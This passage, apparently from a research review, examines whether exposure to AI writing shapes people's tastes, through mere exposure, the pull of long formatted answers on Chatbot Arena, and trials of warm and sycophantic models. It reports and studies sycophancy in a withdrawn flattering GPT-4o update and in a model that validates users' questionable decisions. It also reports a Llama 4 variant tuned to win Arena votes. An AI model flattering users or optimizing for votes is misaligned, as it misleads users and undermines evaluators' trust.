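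The protesters' explanations don't settle why they preferred GPT-4o, because they rarely separate taste from attachment. Of the posts in Wu's study that praised GPT-4o's style or answers, 42% also mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and only 11% gave no other reason. The blind tests cannot separate the two either, because Surge AI did not report how much its evaluators had used GPT-4o, so regular users cannot be compared with newcomers.

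Comparing GPT-4o with its successor has become harder. GPT-4o changed several times in ChatGPT, including an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew because it was excessively flattering. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the later ChatGPT version from its service for developers on 17 February 2026 without leaving a dated copy. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024, so researchers would have to use saved conversations to test the model that people protested about.

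## Does familiarity make people like machine-written text more?

Some people may have come to like GPT-4o's style through long use, because people often grow fonder of things they encounter repeatedly. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect and have found it with invented words, photographs and music. It is unclear whether the effect extends to AI prose. Many readers like AI writing, but that doesn't show that earlier exposure is the reason. Regular users also learn to recognize AI text, which could make them like it less.

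### Zajonc's experiments

*Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) describes three experiments with the same design. In the first, 72 people looked at made-up seven-letter words for about two seconds at a time and pronounced them. They saw some words once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or good. They also rated two words they had not seen.

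All twelve words received better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them no more than twice. The words shown often varied from person to person, so the sound of a word could not explain the result. The second experiment used imitation Chinese characters, which people only looked at, and the effect appeared for eleven of the twelve. In the third, people rated how much they might like the men in yearbook photographs, and nine of the twelve men received higher ratings when their faces were more familiar.

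Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures:

Liking = *a* + *b* × log(number of exposures)

Going from 1 exposure to 10 adds as much liking as going from 10 to 100. Zajonc used this rule to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words. If someone has already met a word a thousand times, ten more encounters add almost nothing to how much they like it.

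If the same rule holds for AI answers, most of the change happens early. With logarithms to base 10, liking rises by *b* between a person's first answer and their 10th, but by only 0.04 × *b* between their 1,000th and their 1,100th. A study of people who already use ChatGPT every day could easily miss an effect that was large in their first week.

### Fluency and boredom

Zajonc suspected that new things cause a slight unease, which fades when nothing bad happens. The most widely accepted explanation today is fluency, the ease with which people take something in. People process a familiar word or face more easily and mistake that ease for liking. If this is right, familiarity should increase liking less when people know why something feels easy, because they can correct for it.

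Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in liking. A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking typically rises and then falls with repeated exposure. This inverted U appeared for things people see but not for things they hear.

Reading is visual, so the same decline might apply to prose. But the experiments typically used drawings, photographs or single words, so they can't show how many pages of a style someone can read before tiring of it.

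### From a repeated item to a style

People rarely read the same AI answer twice, but they repeatedly see the same style. Mere exposure can affect their ratings only if the liking it produces extends to new texts that resemble those they have read.

*Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect* (Gordon and Holyoak, 1983) tested whether seeing some letter strings makes people like similar new ones. Thirty-six people saw sixteen strings that obeyed a set of rules for which letters could follow which. They then rated new strings for liking from 1 to 7, without knowing that any rules existed. New strings that obeyed the rules averaged 4.29, and strings that broke them averaged 3.89. People who had seen no strings beforehand slightly preferred the rule-breaking ones (3.67 against 3.54), so the rule-abiding strings were not more attractive in themselves.

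In a second experiment, with patterns of coloured squares, people liked new patterns less the more they differed from the familiar ones. Later experiments with rules for letter strings had less consistent results: people always learned the rules, but whether their liking extended to new strings depended on the symbols used.

Familiarity can have a similar effect on how people judge sentences. In 2005, Barbara Luka and Lawrence Barsalou reported that people rated new sentences as more grammatical after reading others with the same structure. However, a reader can still dislike a sentence they consider grammatical.

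The theory predicts that people who read a lot of one AI model's writing will come to prefer new texts in that style, even when the texts are unlabeled or on unfamiliar subjects. The preference should be weaker for texts from a model that writes differently. It should grow fastest among newcomers and may reverse after heavy use.

Readers may also tire of some parts of a style faster than others. A stock phrase repeated word for word is close to the repeated items in Zajonc's experiments, so readers might tire of it sooner than of a clear order of paragraphs, which they hardly notice. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI text.

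In terms of the tenant example, coming to like a style more is a change of taste. It should change which of two answers a user chooses, whereas a higher threshold for accepting an answer would not.

### What readers like

The most direct evidence linking AI use to the experience of reading AI text comes from *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025). The researchers asked 297 people to imagine writing with an AI tool and showed them GPT-4 text appearing on screen at different speeds. People who used AI writing tools every day found the text more comfortable to read than less frequent users did, but frequency of use accounted for less than 1% of the variation in comfort.

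Even this small correlation is hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, and they analysed each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes a chance result look more reliable. The question was whether "the way the text appears" was comfortable, so people may have been rating the animation more than the prose. People may also use AI daily because they already find its text pleasant to read.

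Other studies show that many people like AI fiction when they don't know who wrote it. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, took ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each. Of 505 judgments by 101 readers, 67% favoured the AI story. Readers called the AI story kitschier 59.5% of the time, but many didn't see this as a drawback. Readers who defined kitsch as writing that is easy to take in preferred the AI story 80% of the time when they thought it was kitschier, and 52% of the time when they thought the human story was.

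Trained writers are harder to please, but their judgement depends on how developers adapt the model. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short human and AI passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Graduates of creative writing programmes wrote the human versions. The AI versions came either from ordinary models given detailed instructions or from a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on that author's complete works. The readers were 28 people with creative writing degrees and 516 college-educated members of the public, none of whom knew which passages were AI-written.

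The table gives the odds ratio for writing quality (above 1 favours AI) and the approximate chance that a reader chose the AI passage.

| AI version | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with instructions | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning removed much of the usual AI style. An automatic detector identified 97% of the passages from ordinary models as AI-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Among the passages from ordinary models, trained writers were less likely to choose those with higher detection scores, and clichés explained part of this effect. General readers were no less likely to choose such passages.

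These results fit the idea that most people find the default AI style easy and pleasant, but they don't show that exposure to AI is the reason. Klinge and colleagues point out that language models learn to produce the most common continuation of a text, so the models' prose resembles much of what people have already read. Someone who has never used a chatbot could find it fluent after a lifetime of reading conventional human writing.

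Developers also train models on human ratings, which favours styles that raters already liked. In that case, people's preferences shaped the style rather than the other way round.

The difference between trained and general readers doesn't show whether exposure matters either, because writing programmes teach people to notice clichés, and their graduates may also have read more or less AI text than other people. To find out, researchers would have to compare people with similar training who have read different amounts of AI prose.

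### Recognition

Frequent users can become very good at spotting AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had annotators label magazine and news articles as human or AI. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five people who often used AI for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

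To spot AI text, the frequent users relied heavily on words that AI models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and on formulaic structures, such as vaguely optimistic conclusions. Ordinary daily users may do much worse, because these were paid freelancers, and the researchers recruited four of them for having backgrounds like that of the first, who had done outstandingly well. Even in this group, one who had never used Claude and relied especially on vocabulary did worse on articles Claude had written, and another missed most of the articles by o1-pro, a newer reasoning model.

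People can detect a style without disliking it, but they tend to like a work less when they think a machine made it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which thousands of people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-made and then named a favourite. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The link between favouring a picture and judging it human-made was about as strong when the picture was AI-made.

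The same researchers found a similar pattern in an earlier poetry experiment, in which 230 people rated ten poems and then guessed who wrote each one. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a human wrote it, even though the AI poems received higher ratings on average. People may enjoy something less when they believe a machine wrote it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign of a human author. Both explanations could be true, and these data can't distinguish between them.

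Studies that label text as AI-written give clearer evidence, because the researcher controls what people believe about who wrote it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 people in Japan rated the supposed author of a text, were told that AI had written or edited some percentage of it, and then rated the author again. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, most of all for personal writing such as letters. People who knew more about AI reacted less strongly. But people rated the author rather than the text, and a reader can think less of someone for using AI while still finding the letter well written.

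Experience might therefore affect ratings in two opposite ways. It makes people more likely to recognize AI text, but it may also make them mind it less. The detection figures allow a rough comparison of these effects. Suppose readers take one point off any text they believe to be AI-written. The inexperienced group suspected AI articles only 5 percentage points more often than human ones, so AI articles would lose an average of 0.05 points relative to human ones. Frequent users suspected AI articles 89 percentage points more often, so the loss would be 0.89 points. If frequent users took off only a quarter of a point, the loss would still be 0.22 points, more than four times that of the inexperienced group.

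This calculation applies to articles, emails and posts whose author is unknown, but not to ratings inside ChatGPT or on Arena, where people already know that an AI wrote every answer. Users there could still tire of the familiar phrases.

### AI vocabulary in human language

Some words that ChatGPT favours have become more common in human speech and writing. In 2024 Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reported that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words such as "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues found that similar words suddenly became more common in the abstracts of biomedical papers, and estimated that AI had helped to write at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

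The abstracts mainly show that scientists use AI to write. The talks are more interesting because people spoke the words aloud, although some speakers may have been reading a script that AI helped write. Others may have picked up the words from papers or colleagues. People often repeat a word because it comes to mind easily, so someone who says "delve" might still prefer an article without it.

An editing experiment shows that AI style can enter people's writing without a change in their taste. For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. For some texts, they started from an AI draft and edited it until it sounded like them. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but by an automatic measure the edited texts were still closer to AI writing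 than to what the same person wrote alone.

Participants nevertheless thought the edited drafts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did. They may not have noticed the remaining AI style, or may have thought it good enough to keep. Either way, that wording came from the draft, and the study did not test whether people later preferred someone else's AI prose.

### An experiment on exposure

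None of these studies of prose randomly assigned people to read more or less AI text and then measured how much they liked new examples. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) has the closest design. Its randomized trials, with 3,534 people in total, varied how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people's enjoyment of the conversations diverged from their desire to continue them. This research concerned companionship, but a similar trial could test writing style.

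Researchers could recruit 1,000 people who seldom use AI and have each of them read five short articles a day for four weeks, 140 in all. A professional writer and an AI model would each write a version of every article, using the same facts. Four groups of 250 would read the AI version of 0, 10, 40 or 140 articles and the human version of the rest, all unlabeled. Everyone would read about the same subjects, so the groups would differ only in their share of AI prose.

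The day after the last article, and again a month later, participants would read 20 new pairs of articles, also unlabelled. They would choose the better article in each pair and say whether each was acceptable. Some pairs would use a second AI model with a different style, to test how far any liking extends to other AI writing. With 250 people per group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups in the share of AI articles chosen, assuming that share varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

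| Result in the groups that read more AI prose | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They choose the AI article more often | Familiarity increased their liking for the style |
| AI choices rise with 10 or 40 articles but fall with 140 | They came to like the style, then tired of it |
| They reject both versions more often but choose between them as before | Their acceptance threshold rose |
| They choose the AI article less often in every group | They tired of the style early, or learned to recognize it and marked it down |

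Some participants would read AI-written text outside the experiment without knowing it. Klinge and colleagues cite an estimate that AI helped write 24% of corporate press releases in 2024. Random assignment would spread this outside reading evenly across the groups, but the reading would also make the groups more alike and could hide a small effect.

Researchers could separate boredom from recognition by telling a random half of the participants, before the final test, that every article came from an AI model. Recognition would then make no difference in that half, so if heavy readers still avoided the AI versions, they would probably be tired of the style itself. Asking participants which articles they thought were AI-written would not be enough, because people tend to attribute work they dislike to a machine.

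## Have users acquired a taste for long, heavily formatted answers?

People who compare AI answers tend to choose the longer one, and often the one with more lists or bold text. Assistants such as ChatGPT often write this way, so users may have acquired the taste from them. There is strong evidence for the preference but only weak evidence that chatbots caused it. Raters already favoured longer summaries in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have checked whether the same people's taste for length grows as they use AI.

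Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ran a blind comparison website modelled on Chatbot Arena. Of the 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths, 72% went to the longer one. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar pattern in ordinary chats. An answer won only 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.)

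These percentages don't separate the effect of length from that of the model that wrote the answer. If stronger models also write more, longer answers will often win even if nobody cares about length.

### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a method for separating the two, called style control. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula: the length of each answer and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. With *a* and *b* as the strengths of models A and B, the formula becomes

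P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a* − *s*))

where *s* is A's advantage from style:

*s* = 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headings + 0.019 × bold

Each term is a difference between the two answers. For length, LMSYS subtracts B's token count from A's and divides by the total for both. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (20/60) than between answers of 520 and 500 (20/1,020). LMSYS then standardizes the result, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation across all the votes. A logistic regression estimates the four coefficients and the strengths of all the models at the same time.

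Suppose that models A and B are equally strong, that their answers have the same formatting, and that one standard deviation of the length difference, measured as a share of the total, is a third. If A writes 600 tokens and B writes 300, the difference divided by the total is 300/900, or exactly one standard deviation. This adds 0.249 to A's log-odds of winning, so its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.249)), or 56%. If A also used more lists, headings and bold text, each by one standard deviation, its chance would rise only to 58%. On Arena's scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the advantage from length equals about 43 points. A model that is 43 points weaker than its opponent would therefore win half the time if it wrote twice as much.

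LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor. But long answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so a regression cannot reliably separate their effects. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056.

Formatting mattered more on Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes there. After they accounted for the models and other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. When they also accounted for length and wording, the figure fell to 11%, compared with 8% for length. They measured differences between answers differently from LMSYS, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

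### Which models benefited

When Chatbot Arena applied style control to its ranking in August 2024, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The site made the adjusted ranking its default in May 2025.

Compar:IA also adjusts its ranking by default. On 27 July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and a version of Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. These are extreme cases. In their own analysis of 116 models, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.985 between ratings with and without an adjustment for formatting.

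The best-known dispute over style on Arena concerned Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta had entered an experimental version in Arena, where it took second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many people assumed they could download this version, but soon noticed that the public one lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style.

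LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena tightened its rules and tested the public version. According to AiNews, several older models outperformed that version, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

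The two versions may also have differed in substance, but style probably explains part of the gap between them. Chen, Chiang and colleagues found in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that the experimental version dropped in the ranking when they controlled for length, formatting, emoji and tone. Meta had evidently found a way to please voters, but this doesn't show whether those voters had always liked such answers or had learned to like them.

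### Longer answers may be better

A voter who picks the longer answer may prefer it because it contains more information. LMSYS gives the example of reasoning questions, where an answer that shows its steps is both longer and more likely to be right. Style control would then take away some of the credit that models earn for showing their steps, even though doing so made their answers better.

Some of the French results fit this explanation. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 45% when both answers were fairly short, but by only 6% when both were long, as one would expect if voters wanted a complete answer and gained little from further detail. Adjusting the ranking for style also didn't bring it closer to tests of what models can do, as it should have if the preference for style were only a bias. The ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index,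 which combines many such tests, was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for length and wording as well. With only 38 models in the comparison, these differences could be due to chance.

In the RSI Arena experiment, AI agents each trained a model, received people's votes on its answers, and then trained it further. The model that came last in the first round typically wrote 61 tokens per answer. In the second round it typically wrote 508, and its gap to a reference model shrank from 207 points to 35. Both gaps include style control, so the longer answers were probably better in ways other than style, though the control may also undercorrect for very short answers. Another agent's model cut its typical answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with the reference model.

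There is also evidence that people give length too much credit. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges tended to rate answers with factual errors above answers that were too short, perhaps because even someone who cannot check the facts can see that an answer is short.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment in which a website randomly adds or removes formatting while keeping the words the same. This would show how much formatting matters on its own. The effect of length is harder to test, because a longer answer normally contains something extra, even if only repetition.

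### Raters before ChatGPT

In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. The models learned to write longer summaries. People preferred the best model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, but about 65% after the researchers adjusted for length. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so these raters cannot have learned from it to like longer texts.

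The adjustment was small, and a longer summary usually covers more of the post, so these raters may have liked the coverage more than the length. The summaries were also plain text, so the study can't show whether people already liked headings and bold text in answers to everyday questions. Few of them would have seen answers formatted that way before chatbots.

An old preference can still grow, since users who read long answers every day might come to like them even more through mere exposure. If so, the coefficients in style control should rise over time.

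### Have the coefficients changed?

The table gives the style coefficients from Chatbot Arena at two dates and from the two rounds of RSI Arena, held in October 2026.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Chatbot Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
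| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Chatbot Arena's style coefficients hardly changed in eight months, although the later regression also controlled for emoji and tone. LMArena likewise called its style coefficients "fairly stable" in an analysis of votes from April to July 2025. These results suggest that the taste for long answers did not grow rapidly among Arena's voters as a group.

They are weaker evidence about individuals. New voters keep arriving, and if newcomers care less about length than regulars do, the average can stay the same while each person's taste for length grows. By 2024 many voters had also used chatbots for a year or more, and mere exposure probably has most of its effect early on.

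In RSI Arena, the length coefficient more than doubled between two rounds in the same month, too soon for people's taste to have changed that much. The rounds used different models and questions, and each estimate comes from only about a thousand votes. The 95% range for length was −0.036 to 0.370 in the first round and 0.242 to 0.559 in the second, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven. Comparing coefficients from different sites or sets of models is therefore a poor test of whether taste has changed.

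### Signs of fatigue

Some users now complain that AI answers are too long. The AI Downside's *'It Answers in Poetry Now'* (2026) collects a week of Reddit posts from August 2026 in which users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT objected to wordiness and jargon. One was tired of telling Claude to rewrite its summaries in simpler language. The website documents AI's faults and chose the posts, so we can't tell from them how common the complaint is. Several of the users also thought the models had recently changed, which could explain their complaints even if their own taste stayed the same.

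Companies have responded to demand for shorter answers. Anthropic added a "Concise" style to Claude in 2024, and OpenAI gave developers a verbosity setting with GPT-5 in 2025. These controls would be equally useful whether people had grown tired of long answers or had always differed in the length they prefer. If 70% of voters chose the longer answer 80% of the time, and the other 30% chose it only 40% of the time, the longer answer would win 68% of all votes, even though the smaller group usually preferred the shorter one.

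Caoui found that people's tastes in Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 differed mainly over style, including verbosity, formatting and tone. Preferences also depended on the question, and formatting helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance. The same person may want a brief piece of code but a detailed travel plan. Someone could therefore complain about wordiness because an answer didn't suit their question, even if their taste had never changed.

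People could also learn from experience to discount a style. One example comes from peer review at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) measured how reviewers' scores varied with the use of long, non-technical words in a paper's abstract. In 2018, a one-standard-deviation increase in this complexity was associated with a score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By 2025 the link had disappeared (−0.015). Between those years, AI had made elaborate prose easy to produce, and abstracts had become much more complex.

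The papers might have changed in other ways, so Zheng compared the human reviewers with an AI rater whose standard stayed fixed. In early 2025, one family of models reviewed papers from all eight years under the same instructions. The link in its scores stayed almost constant, at 0.080 for the 2018 papers and 0.082 for the 2025 ones. This suggests that the human reviewers had changed, but it assumes that changes in the papers would move human and AI scores in the same direction. The reviewers also varied from year to year, so the makeup of the group may have changed more than any one reviewer's taste.

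A chatbot can easily add headings and bold text to any answer, so its users might learn to ignore them in the same way. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 30% when people voted after a single question, but by only 7% when they voted after several. Perhaps voters rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or tastes.

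### A stable ranking can hide a change of taste

When Chatbot Arena voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger of two unchanged models about as often in August as in January. Their taste for long answers could still have changed, because the stronger model gives longer answers in some pairs and shorter ones in others, so the effects could cancel out.

Suppose the stronger model in each of two pairs leads by 0.7 on the Bradley-Terry scale before accounting for style. Its answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponent's in the first pair and one standard deviation shorter in the second. The table shows how its win rate changes if the length coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

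| | Coefficient of 0.25 | Coefficient of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model writes more | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| Stronger model writes less | 61.1% | 56.2% |
| Average | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The taste for length has nearly doubled, yet the stronger models' average share of wins falls by only half a point. Chen and colleagues, who found the stable ranking, caution that an overall share can hide opposite changes in individual pairs of models. Opposite changes can also cancel out within one pair. If each model writes the longer answer to half of the questions, a growing taste for length will change the winners of many battles but barely change the totals.

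### The missing test

A direct test would let the length coefficient vary with time and with the voter's experience, using only pairs of frozen models:

Log-odds that A wins = the pair's baseline + length difference × (γ + δ × months + ε × experience)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. The baseline accounts for the strength of the two models, and γ is new voters' taste for length at the start. If δ is positive, voters as a whole increasingly favour longer answers. If ε is positive, people who have voted more often favour them more than newcomers do in the same month. Negative values would be consistent with users tiring of long answers. Researchers could add the same terms for lists, headings and bold text.

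The public log that Chen and colleagues used has the data needed for the length test, including voter codes and token counts for both answers. The log leaves out the text, so researchers would have to get formatting data elsewhere. The votes and style measures that LMSYS released from its 2024 analysis could provide it, if researchers can match them to the log.

More recent data allow only part of the test. LMArena's 2025 release includes token and formatting counts, but neither it nor Compar:IA's release identifies returning voters.

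The log is large enough to measure precisely whether voters' preference for length has changed, though nobody appears to have done this. In 2024, voters picked a winner about 730,000 times on frozen pairs. If those votes were independent, they would be enough to detect a change of roughly 0.03 over seven months in the length coefficient, which LMSYS reported as 0.249. News and site faults affect many votes at once, which might double or triple the smallest detectable change, but the test could still detect a moderate shift.

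Several things other than exposure could produce a positive result:

- People who like long answers may enjoy the site more and keep voting. Researchers can check this by comparing each regular voter with their own earlier votes.
- Harder questions may need longer answers. The log labels each question's difficulty, so the taste for length can be allowed to vary with difficulty too.
- The rise in "both are bad" votes may have changed which battles still produce a winner. Researchers could test whether length also predicts these rejections.

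The number of earlier votes measures only experience with Arena. Someone casting a first vote may have used ChatGPT every day for a year, so comparing newcomers with regulars could understate any effect of using chatbots. To find out whether chatbots create the taste for long answers, researchers would have to randomly assign new users to long or short answers and compare their later choices.

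## Does repeated flattery and warmth make people want more of it?

Researchers have run multi-week randomized experiments on warmth and agreement, but not yet on answer length. People who talked to a warm model for four weeks found it less engaging over time, yet they grew sadder about the conversations ending. In a three-week experiment with a model that agreed with them, people felt increasingly understood, but their mood after the conversations did not improve. Most of these effects are small, and neither experiment tested whether people would judge the same answer differently afterwards.

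### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race. Each person used one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which ranged from cold and formal to warm and seemingly eager for a relationship. The warmer versions produced jokes, expressions of emotion and claims of personal experience. Half of the participants discussed their feelings and personal lives, and the other half debated UK policy.

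The researchers made the five versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to a model's internal activity while it writes. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, so that adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made distant ones more likely. For each version, they multiplied the vector by a different number (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) before adding it.

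Users can't easily change a strongly steered model's warmth by asking for a different tone. When simulated users tried, these models moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point warmth scale, while models whose tone was set by written instructions moved by about four points.

After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement. By the twentieth session, their lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the last, this gives

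Change in the lead = 19 × (−0.17 − 0.19) ≈ −6.8 points

Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people growing to like the colder versions more. A general rise in standards would have lowered both sets of ratings, and the mere exposure effect would have raised both. Helson's adaptation-level theory fits the results better. People get used to the level of warmth in the model they use, so both warm and cold models start to seem more ordinary.

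Even at the start, people found the version with half-strength warmth most appealing and liked the warmest version less.

Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points between the warm and cold versions, and that difference did not change significantly over the month. The appeal of warmth therefore faded only in ratings of how pleasant the model seemed. Conversations about personal matters also lost their appeal, whichever version people used. People initially rated them 2.6 points more engaging than political conversations, but that advantage fell by 0.22 points a session, which would leave them about 1.6 points behind by the end.

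### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure that something gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food but still showed signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar. Wanting can also outlast liking, as when a smoker craves cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Similarly, someone might find a nightly chat with an assistant duller than in the first week and still feel uneasy about skipping it.

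Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly as separation distress. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Their sadness rose by an average of 1.92 points a week on a 100-point scale, and faster with warmer versions of the model. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a steadily growing attachment.

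After the month, people who had used a warm version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used a cold one. This result does not depend on the last weekly rating. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once, whether the version was warm or cold made no significant difference a month later.

Participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a study with a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. The average goodbye rate did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions of the model.

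The researchers then sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had grown over the month.

| | Wanting grew | Wanting did not grow |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking grew** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers call the combination of growing wanting and falling liking a signal of dependency. The 23% figure is hard to interpret, because random changes in ratings would produce this combination in about a quarter of people. The comparison between versions is more informative. The combination was roughly four percentage points more common among people who used a warm version than among those who used a cold one.

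The warm versions had no measurable effect on participants' emotional health or loneliness over the month, compared with the cold ones, so lasting benefits of this kind probably don't explain any increased desire for warmth. The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but that benefit shrank with repetition.

### Three weeks with a model that agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied agreement in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their five experiments, with 3,075 US adults, used GPT-4o as an adviser on personal problems. A sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning, and a neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the experiments added a challenging version that offered counterarguments. All versions had the same instructions on tone.

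The first three experiments each took a single session. In the first, people said they valued understanding and validation more from friends and family than from AI. In the second, the sycophantic version provided more of both than the neutral one, but no more useful information. In the third, people who had just used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make someone close to them understand the same problem (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

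The fourth experiment assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no AI at all. Those assigned a version had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, mostly about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People felt more understood by the sycophantic version from the start, and the feeling grew faster than with the neutral one. No other measure taken after each session increased. Mood and certainty, for example, stayed flat or declined slightly.

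People came to feel slightly more understood, but this also happened to some extent with the neutral version, so flattery can't explain all of the increase. The models kept no memory of earlier sessions, so they could not have accumulated knowledge about their users. Perhaps people became better at explaining their problems.

By the end, people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them. They also did not differ in intellectual humility or in how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

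Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from AI can raise people's standards for human relationships, although what people judged in the study was their social life. But the sycophantic version's advice was also more self-centred and less considerate of others, so people who followed it may have had worse conversations with their friends and become less satisfied without changing their standards. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make users blame the other person more, but three weeks of such advice could have a different effect.

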